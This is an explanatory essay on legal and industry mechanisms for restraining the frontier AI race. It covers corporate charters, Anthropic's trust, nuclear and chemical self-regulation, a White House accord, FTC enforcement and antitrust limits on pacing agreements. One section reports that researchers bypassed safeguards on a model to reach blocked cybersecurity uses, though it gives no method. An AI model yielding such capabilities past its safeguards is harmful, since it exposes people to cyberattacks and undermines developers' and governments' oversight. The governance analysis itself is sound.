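In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival's values are good enough and how close the rival is to AGI, and no outsider can invoke the clause. If two companies made this promise but each thought the other careless, neither would have to stop competing or assist the other.

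OpenAI's structure looked like a stronger safeguard. The company began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 that capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors.

On November 17, 2023, those directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Harvard Law*). Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

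It is less clear that the directors were enforcing a safety commitment. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode therefore reveals little about how the board would have judged a dangerous model. But it is strong evidence that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive is not enough when the staff can leave and take most of the company's value with them. A long pause would threaten the value of the staff's shares at least as much as Altman's dismissal did.

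In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In a restructuring completed that October, the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors, and a foundation committee can veto decisions on safety grounds.

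Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School, whom Gioino interviewed, doubts that the new arrangement is much better. Nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board, so mostly the same people are on both sides of any dispute between the two. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if it got in the way of selling shares to the public.

Fried and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI's old board to the one at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever responded in 2022 by giving the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, and later spun off its whole ice cream business. As at OpenAI, the directors used their power once and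 ended up further from their goal. Two cases can't establish a rule, but in both it was easier for the owners or staff to get round the directors than for the directors to stop them.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, chose a different design. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who can't profit from Anthropic's success. They hold a single share that pays no dividends. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the directors it chooses can take part in a dismissal.

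The trustees are a little like Rogoff's central banker, and one of them, Ben Bernanke, used to chair the Federal Reserve. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve renewable one-year terms. The rules that took effect when Anthropic went public in November 2026 divide power among four groups.

| Group | Power | Main limit |
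|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elects four of the seven directors | One of the four needs further approval |
| The seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, enough to choose the other three directors | Their special share lapses once too few of them remain |
| Ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | The founders can outvote them |
| Other employees | A vote on a few matters | Can't act alone |

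The limit on the trust's fourth seat could be decisive. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that nobody can fill or vacate the seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which observers expect the founders to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. If the trust and the founders disagreed about a pause, each would have three directors of its own choosing, and the seventh would need the approval of both.

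The rules for overriding the trust have also changed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected early on that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend or abolish the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the details were secret. Shortly before the share sale, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must lie in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the current rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. That gives Anthropic's staff a formal role in overruling the trust, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their way in 2023.

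Fried considered the earlier shareholder override a strength, because trustees who can lose their jobs will back off before they do something rash. That is a good argument for investors, but the override is a serious weakness in a commitment device, since the trustees would be most likely to back off when a pause was very expensive, which is when rivals would most need to rely on them. Founders and employees may care more about safety than outside investors do, but much of their wealth is in Anthropic's shares. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces the temptation.

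The founders' power is not permanent. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, their special share begins to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, and the company takes it back after another 450 days. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors, so it could become much more powerful in the long run. But the founders would still be in charge during the next few years, when Amodei expects the greatest danger.

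So far the trust has used its powers slowly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, but one resigned in May. The seat was still empty in early October, when loops noted that the chief executive could break a tied vote. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, observed that the remaining trustees knew a lot about foreign policy and economics but seemed to have less expertise in the risk of losing control of AI. Anthropic has since added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

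The trustees also have nothing like an inflation target. Their purpose is to help the company balance profit with the long-term benefit of humanity, and reasonable people could defend either racing or pausing on those grounds. The public can't sue a public benefit corporation for getting the balance wrong, because Delaware law allows only shareholders with a large enough stake to do so. For a listed company, they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

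### Could a company legally bind itself not to race?

A company might try to write a stricter promise into its legal structure. For example, it could promise that its models would never be better than second best, and that it would shut itself down if they took the lead. This trigger is flawed because the company could take the lead without doing anything if the front-runner withdrew its best model. A limit on the compute used in a training run would be easier to judge. But even with a clear trigger, the owners may later want to cancel the promise, and each way of stopping them has a different weakness.

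Section 242 of Delaware's General Corporation Law generally requires a shareholder vote, as well as board approval, to amend a company's charter. This does little to restrain a company whose shareholders also want to race. But a charter can require a larger majority, and only that larger majority can then remove the requirement. It can also give an outsider a special share whose rights nobody can reduce without the outsider's consent.

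The US government got such a "golden share" in U.S. Steel in 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. The share gives the president a veto over closing certain plants. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a mill in Illinois after the administration objected. An outside body could hold a similar veto over large training runs.

The wording of the charter would matter a great deal. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Delaware's Supreme Court protected a class of shareholders from losing their rights in a merger because the company's charter expressly covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Without those words, a company may be able to escape a veto by merging into a new company that lacks it. A charter also binds only the company, not its researchers. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees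 from joining a competitor, so researchers there could leave and race elsewhere.

**A nonprofit owner.** A nonprofit's directors could decide not to enforce the promise, but a state attorney general can sue a charity that abandons its purpose. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general persuaded a court to stop the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey from selling it. He was mainly worried about local jobs, however. An attorney general can choose which promises to defend, and might not defend one that drove a large employer out of the state. Others find it harder to enforce a charity's mission. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, accused it of betraying its mission and lost before a federal jury in May 2026.

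**Destroying assets.** A company could arrange to delete its model weights if it broke its promise. Delaware's courts tolerate some threats to destroy value. In *Moran v. Household International* (1985), they upheld the poison pill, which makes a hostile buyer's stake much less valuable. But in *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), they struck down a pill that newly elected directors could not have cancelled for six months, because it limited a future board's power without authority from the charter. A clause requiring the company to delete its weights would therefore need to be in the charter.

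Creditors would be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and its suppliers would try to stop it from deleting the weights it needs to pay them. A bankruptcy court would try to preserve the weights for the creditors' benefit. The government might also intervene to save a technology it considered vital to national security.

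**Debt.** Creditors would have less reason to object if a breach made the company pay them more. The Italian energy company Enel issued bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed a target for cutting emissions. It missed the 2023 target and had to pay the higher rate. An AI company with $100 billion in bonds would owe another $10 billion a year if a breach raised its rate by ten percentage points. That would cancel the gain from racing in the earlier example, though a court might treat such a steep rise as a penalty.

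A company could persuade a single lender to waive the extra interest. Persuading thousands of bondholders is harder, because the federal Trust Indenture Act of 1939 generally prevents a majority from waiving payments owed to those who disagree. The company could still buy back the bonds before breaking its promise, unless the terms ruled out early repayment and the holders refused to sell.

**Locked shares.** Perhaps the most promising option is to give a known critic of racing a large block of shares, say 90% of the company, that carry votes only if the company breaks its promise. If it does, the critic would take control. Delaware law allows this in principle, since section 151 lets a share's voting rights depend on an outside event, including a finding by another person. An embedded evaluator's report could unlock the votes without anyone in the company having to agree.

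The critic would own most of a company that had just taken the lead in AI. If the company was worth $1.5 trillion, stopping it could cost the critic hundreds of billions of dollars. Even before the trigger, the managers could offer the critic a share of the gains in return for looser terms. Shares without any right to profits, like the one Anthropic's trust holds, would remove the financial temptation, but the critic would then have nothing to lose by giving in to the employees, the government or anyone else who wanted the company to carry on.

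## Industries whose members police one another

Competitors who expect to suffer for a company's mistakes may be stricter with it than its own trustees or shareholders. American nuclear operators and chemical makers each set up a programme on that principle after a famous accident. The nuclear plants became much safer, though other changes probably helped. The chemical makers' programme did little to reduce pollution. In September 2026, at the White House, six AI and chip companies promised to police themselves.

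### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the companies that ran other American reactors realised that a worse accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is a book about INPO.

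A team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant about every two years, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Some work for INPO, and others are experienced operators on loan from rival companies. They watch people at work, test control-room crews in a simulator and judge whether managers tolerate problems they should fix. INPO's standards often exceed legal requirements. At the end of the visit, the team gives the company's chief executive a rating for the plant, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety).

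INPO and its members share the ratings with each other but not with the public. Rees describes a yearly meeting where INPO's president showed the chief executives each company's rating by name. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives have to attend a meeting about the evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his two reactors but knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

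If a company won't fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive takes it up with the company's chief executive and then with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though by 2007 it had never needed to. A suspended company would have trouble getting insurance, and the insurer that many of the operators jointly own also reads INPO's reports.

The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also ties nuclear operators together financially by making them share the bill for a large accident at any of their plants. Devanney, an engineer who writes in favour of nuclear power, argues that this made them each other's insurers and led them to create INPO. But in 1979 each company's share was at most $5 million per reactor, compared with about $158 million today, so fear of a public backlash was probably the stronger motive.

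INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant down. Rees describes how INPO spent years pressing Philadelphia Electric to improve its Peach Bottom plant, without much success. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's criticism had far more effect once the plant was earning nothing. INPO's president wrote a scathing letter about the company's management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

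In the early 1980s a typical American reactor produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants went a year without an emergency shutdown. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels. These figures come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) itself. It is hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

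INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in time. Afterwards, INPO had every American plant study the case.

### Responsible Care and the factories that didn't improve

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join. Nash, who studied codes like Responsible Care, found them only in industries that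 the public or the government considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could decide by how much, and using less paper in its offices could be enough. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but did not expel any for at least the first decade.

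In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that 3,606 factories were required to file with the US Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. The factories belonged to about 1,500 companies, 130 of which were members of Responsible Care in 1990. King and Lenox gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

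Members were dirtier than comparable companies in 1990 and then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, but members cut theirs no faster after the programme began than before, while non-members sped up. A stricter test, based on companies that joined or left, found no significant effect. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. They suggest that membership could hide poor performance, because outsiders found it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones once all of them had signed the same code.

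The dirtier companies may have joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and wanted advice. If so, a simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, tried to correct for this. Each company decides for all its plants whether to join, so they predicted a plant's membership partly from the circumstances of the company's other plants, which shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant studied. They followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no average reduction in pollution from membership. In several versions of the analysis, member plants emitted 7% to 9% more toxic air pollution relative to their size than similar plants, a gap larger than the average plant's yearly improvement of 6%.

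The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which estimated that Responsible Care had cut accidents at members' plants by roughly two thirds. One possible explanation is that an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, whereas few people notice if a factory's emissions fall a little more slowly than they should. If that is right, AI companies would press each other harder to prevent a hacking incident than to keep to an agreed limit on research.

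The association began to require outside certification after 2002. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the association's reply to King and Lenox that a modern management system and outside checks on security had replaced the old codes. Both pollution studies stop before certification began, so they can't show whether it helped. It may not have helped much, because the certifier checks how a company manages its risks, not how much it pollutes, and the company pays the certifier, as factories in Gujarat used to pay their auditors.

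### Why INPO had more power over its members

King and Lenox point out that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, and that those members could be punished by a regulator, the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. King and Lenox conclude that "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but don't compete with it, may need to impose sanctions to back an industry's rules. Antitrust law also limits how far a trade association can punish its own members.

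Nuclear operators had less to lose by helping each other than AI companies do. In INPO's early years most were local monopolies whose prices the state set, so a company that lent its best engineers to another didn't lose customers to it. Safety was also profitable, because a well-run reactor breaks down less often and so produces more electricity to sell. A pause in AI training has no such reward. INPO's record is therefore better evidence that companies will cooperate on safety practices than that they will jointly restrain development.

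*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups were reluctant to join INPO. Nuclear News announced the first exception in July, in *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). A startup with no reactor in operation has less to lose from an accident at someone else's plant than a company that owns ten. New AI companies would similarly have less reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to protect the industry's reputation.

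### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose full title describes it as a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for SpaceXAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* prints most of the text, which fits on one page. The signatories wrote that each company should have four layers of protection:

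1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

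The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

In Homeland Security Newswire, a former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, judges the accord by the three legal requirements for the committee's own agreements. The accord does poorly on all three requirements.

The accord doesn't limit the speed of research or change the companies' commercial reasons to hurry. The newsletter AI Central argues that every signatory already had the four layers in some form.

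An auditor can verify whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what those controls are meant to do, so a company with weak controls could pass.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord names no auditors, puts no agency in charge of compliance and sets no penalties.

The promises have since become a little firmer. Administration officials met the companies on December 3, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates they set.

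| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will put internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The first deadline improves on the September text because anyone can check whether a company has announced an auditor by the end of December. The second is weaker because a company can meet it with low standards, and the third is only an aim. CNA's report mentions no penalty for missing any of them.

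The accord is more like Responsible Care in the 1990s than like INPO. The companies will at least have outside auditors from the start, and six signatories can watch each other more easily than 180 could. But each is less affected by the others' failures than nuclear operators are. All of them may suffer if the public turns against AI, and in one recent poll 64% of American adults thought it was developing too fast. In the short run, though, a company whose model misbehaves may lose customers to the other signatories.

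A law could make AI companies share the cost of one another's accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear operators. Suppose six AI companies each had to pay $10 billion after a catastrophe that any of them caused. If one company's carelessness raised the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, it would cost the other five a combined $2.5 billion in expectation, giving them good reason to send inspectors. The law would not help with a catastrophe so large that nobody was left to collect the money.

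In addition to the White House accord, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that accepted ten principles for responsible AI in December, after a meeting with King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes these as commitments to a "human-centred approach", which would be even harder to enforce than the accord.

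### The case for letting companies police themselves

Defenders of self-regulation can point out that it starts sooner than a law. Nuclear operators founded INPO within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, while Congress has argued about AI for years. Companies also understand their own technology better than officials do. According to National Law Review, detailed rules could soon be obsolete, whereas an independent audit can change along with the systems it covers. Banks and other companies already rely on such audits, on the principle that managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own controls.

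In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, welcomes the accord in many respects but thinks it leaves important questions open. Inspectors from an industry may also learn things that a regulator can't. An engineer may speak more frankly to a colleague from another plant than to someone who can fine her employer, and an experienced operator knows where to look. INPO's private ratings work partly because a chief executive can accept a bad one without a public scandal.

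Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier*, replies that bank examiners are effective only because the government puts them in the bank and can fine it. He expects AI evaluators to end up more like the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. The evaluators would work beside much better-paid staff at the companies they were judging, and many would eventually apply for jobs there. INPO's record partly supports both sides. Its inspectors come from the nuclear industry and return to it, and the plants still improved. However, the NRC could close any of those plants.

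The objection that strict rules would burden newcomers most also applies to the accord. If Congress made the four layers compulsory, the signatories would already comply. AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has called the companies' safety campaign an attempt to lock out competitors. But companies need not all pay the same amount. INPO charges each member based on its number of plants and reactors, and AI companies could pay for a common inspectorate based on how much compute they use.

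### Could a broken pledge count as deception?

American law punishes companies for misleading their customers, so a voluntary promise may become partly enforceable once a company makes it in public. Londono suggests that the FTC could act against a company that broke its pledge. According to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy*, the commission considers a statement, act or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and matters to the consumer's decision.

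A statement that companies "should" hire auditors probably wouldn't meet this test, because it is an opinion. But the signatories also wrote that they were committed to carrying out the controls and audits. If a company announces in December that an independent auditor is checking its models when nobody is, it has made a false statement of fact. The deadlines therefore give the FTC more grounds to act than the accord did. They also give companies a reason to announce as little as possible, since vague promises are harder to break.

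Deception law works better for some promises than others. A customer who lets an AI agent read her email has an obvious interest in whether anyone has tested it. She may not care whether the developer kept a promise to its rivals to train its next model more slowly, and may even get a better product if the developer broke it. A company can also usually avoid a deception charge by changing its policy openly before it acts, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause promise.

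The penalties may also come late. For a first deception, the FTC generally gets an order telling the company to stop, and the company risks civil penalties if it violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises. In 2019 it paid $5 billion, about a month's revenue, for violating the order. A fine of that size would not deter the company in the earlier example, which could gain $10 billion from a year of secret training.

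The FTC's willingness to act depends on who is in the White House. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the commission cancelled its order against Rytr, a company whose AI could write fake customer reviews, partly because the order "unduly burdens" innovation. The administration had told it to review such cases. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the commission has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. Those could include false claims about safety audits.

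The FTC is already investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies. An official confirmed the inquiry the day after the companies signed the accord, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later the commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the commission also wants marketing materials, which would let it compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

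The subpoenas give the FTC access to documents that the companies' own evaluators may not get, though they are not a finding that anyone broke the law, and the inquiry isn't about compliance with the accord. Several states can also pursue a company, even if the federal government wants to protect it. Engadget reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws the day before the subpoenas.

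### Nineteen days without Fable

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can act against a frontier developer within hours. On June 2, Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary scheme for testing new models before release. Amazon researchers then bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's new Fable 5 model and could use it for cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to block. On June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, according to a source quoted in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026). The source said Fable had already passed the government's own tests.

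Four and a half hours after the first call, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls that banned access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company said other models on the market could do the same things, and that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. A White House official called the controls a last resort after officials had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate.

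The department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again two weeks later. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Anthropic made these promises while two of its best products were off the market, whereas the companies that signed the accord in September faced no comparable threat.

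A court might have stopped the government, because it is unclear whether export controls apply to the way foreigners use Anthropic's models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that the controls cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Anthropic's models stay on computers in the United States, and foreigners use them over the internet. But a lawsuit takes months, and De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks AI companies probably go along with the government because resisting would be worse for them.

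This is strong evidence that *q*, the chance that an enforcer acts, can be high for an AI company when officials want to act. It is weaker evidence that the government could enforce a slowdown, because the order restricted who could use two finished models but did not forbid Anthropic from training another. Locking out foreign employees could still have slowed its research. The action was also unpredictable. A company that passes the government's tests and still loses its product has less reason to prepare carefully for the next test.

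The government has since kept the rules of its testing scheme secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a licensing system in practice and notes that it is unclear even which models are covered. De Mooy suggests publishing the capability level that triggers a review while keeping the tests classified, as the government long did with encryption, where exporters knew which key lengths needed approval. The same approach could add a penalty to the accord. Congress could, for example, bar a company from releasing its next frontier model until an approved auditor had confirmed that its controls worked. The companies would know in advance what they had to do, and each could see that its rivals faced the same penalty.

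## Agreements among competing companies and antitrust law

Without a law that penalises all of them, AI companies could try to restrain each other by agreement. Competitors in other industries have long made secret agreements to keep prices high. Groups that do this are called cartels. They are illegal in most countries, so a member can't go to court when another cheats, but some have still lasted for decades.

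### How cartels police their members

In a typical cartel, each company promises to sell less than it could to raise the price. Each is then tempted to sell a little extra at the higher price. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed the evidence and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others went on for more than a decade. Cheating ended some, but the bigger problems were new competitors and quarrels over how to change the agreement when the market changed.

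In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that the authorities had caught, which had lasted about eight years on average. Cartels with a plan for compensating members who sold less than their share were less likely to break up. In the 1990s, for example, members of the cartel for lysine, an animal-feed additive, reported their sales every month, and a company that sold too much was supposed to buy from one that had sold too little. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, though a cartel in trouble also has more cheats to retaliate against. Impatience for profit also made a break-up more likely, so an agreement among AI companies may not last if they expect the race to be over in a few years.

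The European steel cartel of 1926 required each country's producers to pay one dollar into a common fund for every ton they made, and fined them four dollars for every ton above their quota. German producers kept exceeding their quota, paid most of the fines, and got the fines reduced in 1927. The cartel had collapsed by 1931. Because it held its members' money, it could collect fines without a court, but four dollars a ton was too little to deter producers who had orders to fill.

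Other cartels have hired an outsider to help run their agreements. From 1971 to 1999, the main European makers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in plastics and rubber, divided up their market with the help of a Zurich consultancy, known from 1993 as AC-Treuhand. It kept the original agreements in its safe, collected sales figures, calculated how far each company had strayed from its quota and helped to settle disputes. It also reimbursed travel expenses so that the companies' own accounts would show no trips to Zurich.

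AC-Treuhand was a monitor and mediator with no power to punish. The cartel lasted 29 years and ended after one member, Akzo, reported it to the European Commission in return for immunity. The Commission fined AC-Treuhand a symbolic €1,000 in 2003, then €348,000 in 2009 for doing similar work for makers of plastic additives. AC-Treuhand argued that it couldn't have restricted competition in markets where it sold nothing. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2015.

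The peroxide case is an encouraging sign that a trusted record-keeper can help companies keep an agreement they can't enforce in court. But the peroxide makers earned more by restraining competition, whereas AI companies would have to give up revenue. The peroxide makers could also measure compliance in tons, while AI companies don't yet agree on what to measure.

### Why a pact to slow down may be illegal

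Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can face heavy fines, its managers can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Courts treat some agreements, including bare agreements among competitors to limit output, as illegal "per se", without looking at their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

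A pacing agreement could fall into the first group. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court will view a collective promise to slow capability development very differently from a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The firm thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court has put in the per se group.

In two cases, the US Supreme Court ruled against agreements among competitors despite their possible benefits to the public. In 1978 it struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court replied that anyone who thinks competition itself is dangerous must take the argument to Congress. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the government raised the lawyers' fees, even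 though higher fees might have improved the clients' defence.

An agreement among competitors to slow a technology can break antitrust law even when prices don't change. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the agreement.

Daimler and Akzo both benefited from leniency programmes, which the United States also has. The first company to confess escapes the worst penalties, so each cartel member has a reason to confess before the others do. An AI company that wanted to leave an illegal pacing pact could do the same. No court would enforce the pact, and its members could be punished for keeping it.

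Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. They can lower their antitrust risk in several ways, described below, which differ in how much they would protect a joint slowdown.

| Route | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason for joint research, and single instead of triple damages if the companies notify the government | Generally doesn't cover promises to restrict members' other research |
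| Guidance from the antitrust agencies | Reassurance about sharing technical warnings, as in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity | Doesn't stop customers or states from suing |
| Business-review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a particular plan | It can change its mind, and others can still sue |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against antitrust suits, which companies coordinating medical supplies used during the pandemic | Needs the government to sponsor and supervise it |
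| New exemption | Whatever Congress chooses to allow | Has to pass |
| Law that sets the limit itself | Companies obey the law and need no agreement with each other | Has to pass |

Companies can also lobby together for a legal limit on the pace of AI development, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. An agreement on pace doesn't get the same protection just because politicians informally requested it. In September 2026 the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on frontier developers to immediately negotiate a pacing framework and let third parties verify it. Their statement, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), doesn't mention antitrust law. A state can shield an agreement from federal antitrust law only if it adopts a clear policy and actively supervises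 the companies.

### The request for an exemption

In his first essay on pacing, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had already tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

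The administration was unsympathetic. FTC chairman Ferguson said that combining regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way to keep competitors out. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both.

Other officials said an exemption was unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and mentioned the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a model. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, also saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic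 and Google, as OpenAI had been doing for weeks.

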